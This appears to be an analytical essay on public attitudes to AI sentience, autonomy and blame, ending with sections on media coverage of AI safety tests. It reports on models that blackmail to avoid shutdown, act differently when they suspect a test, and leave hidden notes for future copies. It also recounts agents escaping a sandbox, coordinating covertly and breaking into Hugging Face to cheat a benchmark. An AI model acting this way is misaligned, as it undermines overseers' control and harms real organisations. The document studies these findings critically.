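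The published effect size for the change in moral concern, *d* = 0.59, compares how much the two groups changed their answers. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the rise of 12.5 points is only about a third of a standard deviation. Some of the rise may have been politeness or compliance, since right after the conversation participants saw their original answers and were invited to change them if their view had changed. The researchers planned to question them again about a month later, which would show whether the effect lasted.

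People's doubt that digital humans have feelings probably explains much of the low concern for them. Participants who rated a being's capacity to suffer ten points higher rated harming it about 6.5 points worse, while a ten-point difference in intelligence went with a difference of only 1.2 points. These are correlations, but they fit Gray and colleagues' finding that people who see experience in a being are more reluctant to harm it.

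The arguments in the conversation raised the average rating but did not bring people closer to agreement. The initial ratings of digital humans' capacity to suffer had a standard deviation of 36.5. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so people's answers must have bunched towards the two ends. After the conversation, the standard deviation of these ratings was 37.1, and that of the harm ratings had risen from 36.1 to 39.0.

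The video, the pleas and the arguments each moved the average by between 5 and 10 per cent of the scale. In all three cases people answered within the same session, so the effects may be smaller a week later. But they may be larger for devoted chatbot users, who might spend hours a day on what the participants did for only minutes.

### Blake Lemoine and other frequent users

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, convinced him that it was sentient. He argued that LaMDA needed legal protection and lost his job (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Very few experts or laypeople agreed with him. The AIMS survey of Americans ran in 2021 and 2023, before and after the affair, and belief in sentient AI barely changed. Sentience Institute found reliable changes in only nine of 93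 comparisons between the two waves. People did see more mind in AI by 2023, but ChatGPT, which was released between the waves, is a likelier cause than Lemoine.

Lemoine had talked with LaMDA himself, whereas most people had only heard about it. Many more people now have long conversations with chatbots, and Fortune (2026) reports that some users are becoming convinced that theirs are conscious. If conversation persuades people, frequent users should be more likely to see consciousness in a chatbot. Live Science reports that Colombatto and Fleming's survey found this pattern.

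This correlation does not show that using a chatbot changes people's beliefs. Someone who already suspects that ChatGPT is conscious may find it more interesting and use it more. Or people who readily see human traits in pets, cars and computers may both enjoy chatbots and believe they have minds. The harm game is some evidence that use affects belief, since ratings rose after a short interaction. But its chatbot had been set up to claim consciousness, which most chatbots do not do.

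Comparisons between groups suggest that ordinary chatbot use has little or no effect on belief in sentient AI. Participants recruited through Prolific had more experience with AI than panel members, but fewer of them believed in sentient AI. Nationally, belief stayed level as chatbot use spread. These comparisons could miss an effect if use persuades some people and dissuades others, or if later users were more sceptical to begin with. The best test would be to give randomly chosen people a chatbot for several months and compare their beliefs with those of people without one.

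### Will society divide over machine feelings?

Caviola thinks relationships with chatbots could start a political fight. In *AI rights will divide us*, he predicts that people will disagree a lot about whether AIs are sentient and what rights they deserve. On one side he expects people who have grown attached to AI friends and partners, or who worry about mistreating them. On the other he expects companies and customers who do not want to pay for AI welfare, people who fear giving machines power, and people who do not care about beings so unlike themselves. The revised version, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026), adds that the disagreement will be hard to resolve because consciousness is difficult to define and measure. Caviola has also described two other possible futures, lasting scepticism and gradual acceptance, and considers widespread violence unlikely.

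So far the AIMS figures look more like lasting scepticism. The share of Americans who believe in sentient AI has hardly changed since 2021, despite rapid progress in AI. Support for legal rights has fallen, and among people with an opinion, the share opposed rose from 62 per cent in 2023 to 69 per cent in 2026. Many people are also undecided. In late 2024, 40 per cent of the panel sample were unsure whether sentient AI was possible.

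Caviola's prediction concerns machines much more humanlike than most people have met. The AIMS percentages are also weak evidence of how strongly people feel, and a small but devoted minority can start a serious conflict, as animal rights campaigners have sometimes done. But the figures show that better AI is not enough to create a growing group of believers. The prediction therefore depends heavily on emotional bonds, and imagining a year of friendship did little to convince people that Emma had feelings. Real friendships with chatbots might do more, and researchers could test this by surveying the same users over several years.

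If a dispute over AI rights develops, it may follow party lines. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed answers from 2,401 Americans who took part in AIMS in 2021 or 2023. Political orientation and the tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things both helped to predict all six of the respondents' forecasts about a world with sentient AI, including whether people would exploit its labour or treat it cruelly. But people who forecast cruelty to AIs don't necessarily oppose it, so these results only hint at how people would divide over AI rights.

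According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI from becoming a legal person, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and also covers animals and the environment, so it is weak evidence of attitudes to chatbots. More recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. By that reasoning, nothing Emma said or did could count as evidence of feelings.

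## Does a machine seem dangerous because it feels or because it acts on its own?

The best experiments so far suggest that people worry slightly more about a machine that acts on its own than about one that feels. Pauketat and colleagues told 2,702 Americans from Prolific about Corion, the invented AI assistant, and varied whether it acted independently and whether it had feelings. People expected slightly more harm from AI when Corion acted independently, in all three experiments that varied this. Giving Corion feelings increased the harm people expected in only one of three experiments, perhaps because participants assumed that a machine with feelings would also act for itself.

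### Four versions of Corion

Every participant learned that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. They then read seven statements and a short anecdote that differed between groups. Experiment 1, with 254 people, compared the independent Corion that reads about the wind with the one that waits to be switched on. Experiment 2, with 256 people, varied whether Corion had feelings. One group read that Corion "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature" and stayed content long afterwards, while the other read that it felt nothing and could not perceive the world around it.

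Everyone then read about Corion's bad day at work, when the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. These covered how people should treat AI, whether AI may harm the participants themselves, other Americans or future generations, and whether participants supported three global bans, one each on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

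In the first two experiments, each description mentioned only one quality, leaving participants to guess about the other. Someone who read that Corion enjoys a breeze might also assume it has plans of its own. Experiments 3 and 4 therefore used a crossed design, in which each participant read about one of four Corions: neither autonomous nor sentient, only autonomous, only sentient, or both.

The researchers measured the effect of autonomy by comparing the two autonomous Corions with the two that were not. Each pair contained one Corion with feelings and one without, so any effect of feelings was the same in both pairs. They measured the effect of feelings the same way. Experiment 3 had 741 participants and Experiment 4 had 1,451.

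The paper reports that 114 people failed the attention check in the Experiment 4 group whose Corion had neither quality. This must be a misprint for 14, because the researchers lost only 79 of the 1,530 people they recruited. Of those 79, 13 had a technical fault and 52 failed the check in the other three groups, which leaves 14. The error matters because losing 114 people from one group could have made it differ from the others in more than what its members had read.

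The table gives the effect sizes (*d*) of describing Corion as autonomous or sentient. Those for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics. A dash marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

| Experiment and quality | Mind perception | Concern for how people treat AI | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 | – |
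| 2, sentience | 2.14 | – | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3, autonomy | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.24 | – |
| 3, sentience | 2.48 | 0.41 | – | −0.15 |
| 4, autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.11 | – |
| 4, sentience | 1.96 | 0.28 | – | – |

Sentience and autonomy both made people see much more mind in Corion, and sentience had the larger effect. Both also tended to increase moral concern for AI. In Experiment 4, concern was lowest when Corion had neither quality, and it was no higher when Corion had both than when it had only one.

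Autonomy therefore made AI seem both more dangerous and more deserving of good treatment. In the AIMS surveys, people who saw more risk in AI tended to care less about how people treat it, but the Corion results show that something can make people more afraid of AI without making them less sympathetic to it.

The effect of autonomy on perceived harm was consistent but weak, averaging about 0.16 across the three results when weighted by sample size. In Experiment 4 it was 0.11, which means that a random person who had read about an autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a random person from the other groups about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if autonomy made no difference. Sentience had an effect of about 0.06 in that experiment, too close to autonomy's to rank the two with confidence. The case for autonomy depends more on Experiment 3, where the gap was wider,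 and on the effect appearing in three separate samples.

I would expect a small effect here because the harm questions were about robots and AIs in general, so participants had to generalise from one imaginary assistant to a whole technology. Corion also used its independence only to read about the weather. An assistant that ignored an order might have worried people more.

This is consistent with the paper's overall conclusion that sentience changed reactions more than autonomy did. That conclusion comes from averaging the effects on seven outcomes, which gives 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Ratings of Corion's mind make up much of that average, so it is a poor measure of fear.

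Autonomy never changed support for the bans. Sentience raised it in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and left it unchanged in Experiment 4. This pattern looks more like chance than a real effect. The measure may also have missed an effect, since none of the bans was about independent machines and each already had at least 70 per cent support in 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

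### Why feelings might suggest independence

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in Experiment 2 feared a sentient Corion because they assumed it was also autonomous. The description was only about feelings, yet it raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by 37 points out of 100. This fits the earlier finding that many people include free will in the meaning of "sentience". In Experiments 3 and 4, participants knew whether Corion was independent, so they had less need to guess, and feelings no longer increased perceived harm.

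Assumed autonomy might explain about half of the effect of feelings on perceived harm, based on a rough comparison of the first two experiments. In Experiment 1, perceived autonomy rose by 63 points and perceived harm rose by about 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, the 37-point rise in perceived autonomy in Experiment 2 should have added about 0.28 points of perceived harm, but the actual increase was 0.53. The estimates are imprecise enough that assumed autonomy could also explain all of the effect.

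Autonomy increased perceived harm even in the crossed experiments, which specified whether Corion had feelings. This suggests that people don't fear autonomous machines only because they assume those machines feel, although participants in Experiment 1 rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher on sentience.

Another possible reason for the change after Experiment 2, according to Pauketat and colleagues, is that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people were reading very different news about AI. They also wondered whether the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had confused participants, but when they removed the labels in Experiment 4, feelings again had no reliable effect on perceived harm. A better test would describe a sentient Corion to everyone in a single experiment and tell only some of them that it cannot act independently.

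Americans also separate feeling from independence when they think about real systems. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 adults in 2023 to what extent LLMs have each of 14 capacities. People who gave LLMs higher ratings for seeking power also tended to give them higher ratings for having their own motivations and deciding their own goals. Ratings for emotions and feelings formed a second group, and ratings for reasoning, friendliness and respect for human values formed a third.

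In the same survey, people who saw more mind in LLMs tended to see less threat in AI. This seems to contradict the Corion experiments, but the survey measured mind by averaging all 14 capacities, including "being friendly with humans" and "maintaining human-safe goals". Someone who thinks LLMs have those two capacities has a good reason not to fear them. Comparing perceived threat with only the ratings for power-seeking and independent goals would be more informative. People can also think a machine is dangerous while denying that it feels anything, although some do infer that a machine without a mind is not dangerous.

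### Trust in a clever machine

When people decide whether to take a chatbot's advice, how intelligent they think it is seems to matter more than whether they think it has feelings. In a quiz about national populations run by Colombatto and colleagues, the answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT differed from the participant's own on 39 per cent of questions, and participants switched to it in 58 per cent of those cases. Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher on a 100-point scale switched roughly three percentage points more often.

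People who credited ChatGPT with more capacity for feelings such as fear or happiness took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional machine may seem volatile, biased or unpredictable. They also think the opposite effects of intelligence and feeling may explain why ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were nearly unrelated to how often people took its advice.

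However, the quiz results are correlations and may reflect differences between kinds of users. People who often used social AI, such as Replika, saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Use of ordinary chatbots wasn't related to either.

Trusting the advice did not help participants. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. People who received more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it, and participants did not grow more cautious as the quiz went on. Their trust seems to have depended more on what they already thought of ChatGPT than on how accurate the advice was.

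The intelligence scale included planning, choosing and deciding, which are also part of acting independently. People who credited ChatGPT with these abilities relied on it more, but Corion's independence made people more worried. This may be because people welcome a machine that makes decisions for them, as ChatGPT did when it chose an answer to their question, but distrust one that chooses what to work on, as Corion did. No study has yet compared the two directly.

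### Tools, teachers and thieves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to give, in their own words, the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and sorted 11,790 usable answers into 20 themes. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent and an assistant and a robot at 8 per cent each. Smaller groups compared AI to a genie or a child (4 per cent each), a friend (2 per cent), a god (1 per cent) or a thief (0.5 per cent).

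Few people used openly menacing metaphors for AI. One person compared it to a tame wolf, which is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". But the question was about how AI works, so people may have answered without mentioning what they feared. Far more Americans say in the AIMS survey that AI may harm people than chose a frightening metaphor here.

The researchers also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. They counted a metaphor as human-like, as with "AI is a teacher", when a language model estimated that "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period, as comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common and those to computers and search engines less so. The metaphors also became warmer (friendlier and more caring), while the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent.

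This does not necessarily mean that more people had come to believe machines have feelings, and the AIMS figures suggest they had not. People can see AI as a teacher or an assistant without believing it has an inner life. One participant called AI a genius friend without "a high emotional capacity", and another called it a robot that tries to think but "has no feelings".

People whose metaphors for AI were warm or implied competence also said they trusted it more, and both qualities predicted trust about as well as how often someone used AI. How human the metaphor was mattered less. Thieves and friends are both human, but people who called AI a thief trusted it much less, usually because they thought it steals creative work or jobs. The role people give a machine may therefore predict their trust better than how human they make it.

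Demographics and AI use accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors raised this to 21 per cent. Cheng and colleagues point out that these results cannot show whether metaphors change attitudes or only express them. Their study measured what people said about trust, which Colombatto and colleagues found can differ from what people do.

### Intentions and blame

People are quick to talk about what a machine intends. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), observers see intentions even in very simple objects that move or behave in the right way. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review that found users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they admit have none. They do so most when a system produces language and responds to what they say. Blame is a stricter test of what people believe, because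 they must say who should answer for some harm.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this by giving British and American participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. One of the five experiments varied how much the AI decided for itself, and about 50 people read each version. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

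| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power and money, and chose hacking | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the method. They did not blame it even more when it also chose the goal, although an AI that seeks power seems far more alarming than one that takes a bad shortcut. Blame may already have been near its limit once the AI had chosen to commit a crime. Blame also concerns past harm, so people might blame both AIs equally and still fear the power-seeking one more.

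Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the orders and a human did the hacking. People blamed a human who obeyed an order to hack banks more than an AI that obeyed the same order, with blame scores of 87 and 47. They seem to assume that a human could have refused. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human's blame score was 94 and the AI's was 26.

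Other details of the story also changed how people judged the user. In one version, the user asked only for money, a language model planned the hacking, and a separate software tool carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding a developer who had neglected safety testing also made the user seem less responsible, but hardly changed how people judged the AI. A company could therefore influence whom the public blames by how it describes its product.

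People can blame a machine without thinking that it matters morally. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarizes research in which people saw AI as moderately capable of doing wrong but barely capable of being wronged. In one study, they showed less moral concern for AI and robots than for apple trees and murderers.

Seeing a mind in an AI may lead people to blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average they gave 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 per cent to the company, 17 per cent to the government and 8 per cent to the AI. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

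Joo then ran two experiments that made the AI more humanlike for some participants. In one, the AI had the biography of a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated this AI's fault at 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 for an AI without the biography. They did not feel more threatened by it, or blame anyone else less.

In the other experiment, participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility. An AI called Tony, described as playing the guitar and making intentional decisions, received 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a nameless AI. The company's share fell from 29 to 23 per cent. Joo sees a risk that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but the evidence is weak. Both differences were statistically significant only because Joo used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. Since the shares had to add up to 100, any increase in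 the AI's share also had to reduce someone else's. The descriptions made the AI seem both more emotional and more capable of thought, so the experiment cannot show which of the two people were responding to.

A newer study found little connection between blame and mind perception. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Of those who passed the checks, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself. Blame correlated only weakly with how much agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) the jurors saw in AI, and chance could explain both correlations. But the jurors rated the AI systems they use every day, whereas Joo's participants rated the AI in the story. Two thirds of the jurors also gave their everyday systems the lowest possible score for feeling, which left little variation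 that could correlate with blame.

Some jurors cited what the AI had done without permission. One assigned it 65 per cent of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Others blamed the AI less because its behaviour depended on the company that deployed it. Jurors gave the AI some fault in about 37 per cent of verdicts in the data-loss case, compared with 16 per cent in a case where a scammer used AI to fake a kidnapping. However, the company had also contributed to the data loss, so the AI's independence may not be the only reason for the gap.

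An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so Nguyen and colleagues next told the jurors to divide the fault among the company, the user and the victim. In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company. Some jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but even allowing for this, blame moved towards the user or victim in 27 per cent of verdicts.

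One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. Where courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, that change would cut compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

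## What happens to a safety experiment on its way to the public?

Participants in the blame experiments read about crimes that psychologists had invented. In 2025 the public read a similar story in the news, about an AI that threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he called off its shutdown. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had invented the executive and his affair to test how AI models behave under pressure. The articles generally mentioned this, but several headlines left it out.

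### What the 96 per cent counts

The story reached the press twice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on the model's safety tests. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

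A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Each played Alex, an email assistant that could send messages without human approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions made serving American interests its primary goal. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

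The researchers ruled out honest ways for Alex to prevent its replacement. They used emails to imply that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Alex could accept its replacement, but blackmail looked like the only way to protect its goal. The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

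They ran each version 100 times with each model. The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail. The last row is a simple average of Anthropic's published rates.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
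| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | about 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 0% |

The 96 per cent is therefore the result of the two highest-scoring models in the version that produced the most blackmail. It does not measure how often an assistant in a real office would blackmail someone, because that also depends on how often an assistant faces replacement with a secret to exploit and nobody to appeal to. If that happened on one working day in a million, a 96 per cent rate would mean about one attempt per million working days. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these situations to be common.

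Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, along with two other prohibitions, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. The model still disobeyed an explicit order in more than a third of runs, which a company would be unlikely to tolerate from an employee.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in a test. In 21 per cent of 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real, and it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of those. In 65 per cent of runs, it wrote that it was in a test, and it resorted to blackmail in 6.5 per cent of those. Even if every undecided run ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be about 30 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent when the model wasn't asked whether it was in a test. Anthropic thinks its tests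 may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in real settings, but warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

### Four reports of the same tests

In May 2025, the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* covered the system card. The study of 16 models followed in June. Fortune covered it in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), as did the local television station Fox 5 New York in *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*.

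| Report | Setting | Rate | Motive | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Fictional company, only two choices | "Often" | "Self-preservation" | Anthropic saw no major new risk |
| Axios | Fictional emails, no mention of the limited choices | "On multiple occasions" | To preserve its own existence | Executives called the released model safe |
| Nolan | Fictional tests, limited choices explained | 96% for two models, 79 or 80% for three | To protect their goals or existence | Real settings offer more alternatives |
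| Fox 5 New York | Simulated workplaces, limited choices in a late quotation | None given | To avoid shutdown | No documented cases |

All four reports said the setting was fictional. Only Fox 5 added that nobody had documented such behaviour in real use, although its headline was the most frightening of the four. The BBC and Axios could not have quoted Anthropic's statement about this, because it came out a month after their articles.

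News reports had more trouble conveying how often the models attempted blackmail. The BBC reported that extreme responses were "rare and difficult to elicit" and also that the model would "often" attempt blackmail. Both phrases come from Anthropic, and both can be true, because a response can be rare overall but common in a test that researchers built to produce it. The article didn't explain this. Nolan gave exact figures but called DeepSeek-R1's 79 per cent the lowest rate, when seven of the 16 models had scored lower. The first chart in Anthropic's report may have contributed to this mistake, because it included only five models, all at 79 per cent or above.

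Axios distorted a finding by cutting short a quotation from Apollo Research, an outside group that had found an early version of Claude Opus 4 trying to write self-spreading computer worms and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo's full sentence, in the system card, adds that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Fox 5 reported that models blackmailed more when they "believed" the setting was real. Anthropic had tested this only on Claude Opus 4, and had recorded what the model wrote, which is weaker evidence than the word "believed" suggests.

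Headlines varied more than the articles did. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) mentioned the setting in just two words. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* made the reader the victim, though the article described the test scenarios. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", which attributes an attitude to the model as well as an ability. These are a few English-language examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error was.

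Most of the language describing the models in human terms came from Anthropic rather than from journalists. The system card referred to "self-preservation". The June report attributed harmful actions to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said that models "calculated" them to be the best path, wording that Nolan quoted. Psychologists have begun to test how such wording affects readers, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages from Anthropic's report for that purpose.

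Anthropic was less certain about motive in the body of its report than in its summaries. It said it could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about what was good for the company, or suspicion of the set-up. Most news reports gave self-preservation as the motive, which is also the easiest of the three to fit into a headline.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported that Anthropic faced a backlash on social media for revealing what its model had done in a safety test, and worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. She wanted companies to publish their results with enough context for the public to understand them, but thought nobody had yet worked out how to do that.

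### Stories about evil AI

In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test. The company concluded that earlier models' tendency to blackmail came from the internet text they had first learned from. It also concluded that their later safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, had not prepared them to act on their own with tools such as email.

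*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the same work, suggests that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might, having probably learned from science fiction how such characters behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, a Claude model misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name. The researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

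These results fit the science fiction explanation but do not prove it. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories had not caused the problem. A more direct test would be to train a model on text without evil AIs and see whether it still resorts to blackmail.

The headlines focused on the stories about evil AI. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) both rightly attributed the claim to Anthropic. But neither headline mentioned the other half of the explanation, the gap in Anthropic's own safety training. The Next Web did begin its article by stressing that the company, the executive and the affair in the experiment were all fictional.

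In the Euronews article *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) reported that later models "never" blackmailed anyone anymore. Anthropic's claim was about one set of tests, and its tests had involved only fictional victims. A reader could conclude that Claude used to blackmail real people and is now certain not to. Leistner did explain one of the main findings, that Claude learned better from ethical reasoning than from examples of correct behaviour alone.

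The experiments behind that finding also show why a perfect score should be treated with some caution. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as much.

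A model can also do well on a test because its training resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic says it did not train those later models on such scenarios. Their training text may still have included the blackmail test, which Anthropic published in 2025. That could matter because Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

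### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks AI agents to exploit weaknesses in practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. Nobody had planned the break-in as part of the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, but had tried to keep the models off the internet.

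OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives the fullest account. The agents found security flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they left messages for one another in a system meant for installing software. Between 10 and 12 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers in search of the answers to the test, and they obtained some private data. Later that month, they gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

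Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

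The August account was less flattering to OpenAI. A team there had noticed in late May that agents were using the message system and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not know how important this was. Axios put the missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI also revised its account of what the agents were doing, and "hyperfocused" is a poor description of the behavior it now reports. Many agents had found the hidden answer days before they stopped. They carried on attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that they also needed to reach the answer in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they reached it, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores. Some agents had even stopped working on their own tasks and were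 collecting passwords and information for what they called the "swarm".

News organisations used more dramatic language than OpenAI did. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, reported that OpenAI said its models "went rogue". OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain that phrase, which suggests a rebellion, whereas OpenAI described an extreme attempt to cheat in a test. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) included a question for OpenAI about how the model had rationalised its behaviour.

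The agents' written reasoning gives a partial answer. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but added that the goal was a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, until a third agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. As with the blackmail tests, these notes may not show what caused the behaviour.

Anthropic deliberately removed every honest way to succeed from its blackmail tests, and the break-in makes that feature look less artificial. OpenAI did something similar by accident, because ExploitGym contained 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed in their messages. The main difference is that Anthropic's researchers gave the model the means of blackmail, while OpenAI's agents found their own way into Hugging Face.

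Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no such misalignment in real use should therefore not reassure anyone in late 2026. The break-in does not fit Anthropic's category exactly, since nobody had threatened to replace the agents. But it was harmful, nobody had ordered it, and it affected a real company. CBS News reports that Anthropic has had an incident of its own, in *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*.

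### Are the models scheming?

Researchers disagree about whether words such as "scheme" and "deceive" belong in reports of these tests. They usually define scheming as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the evidence for scheming is weaker than researchers often claim. All of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, so they do care about AI risk.

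They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Such moments excited researchers, but nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce an apt phrase by chance. Herb Terrace then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

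Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research, starting with its reliance on anecdotes. OpenAI's GPT-4 became famous for hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The story reached the New York Times. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

The blackmail study is stronger evidence than an anecdote, because Anthropic counted results over 100 runs and included a version with no threat and no conflict, in which no model resorted to blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues object that the story steered the models towards blackmail. Such a test shows that a model can write a blackmail threat, but reveals little about how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. They also question Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take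 potentially harmful actions", pointing out that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage.

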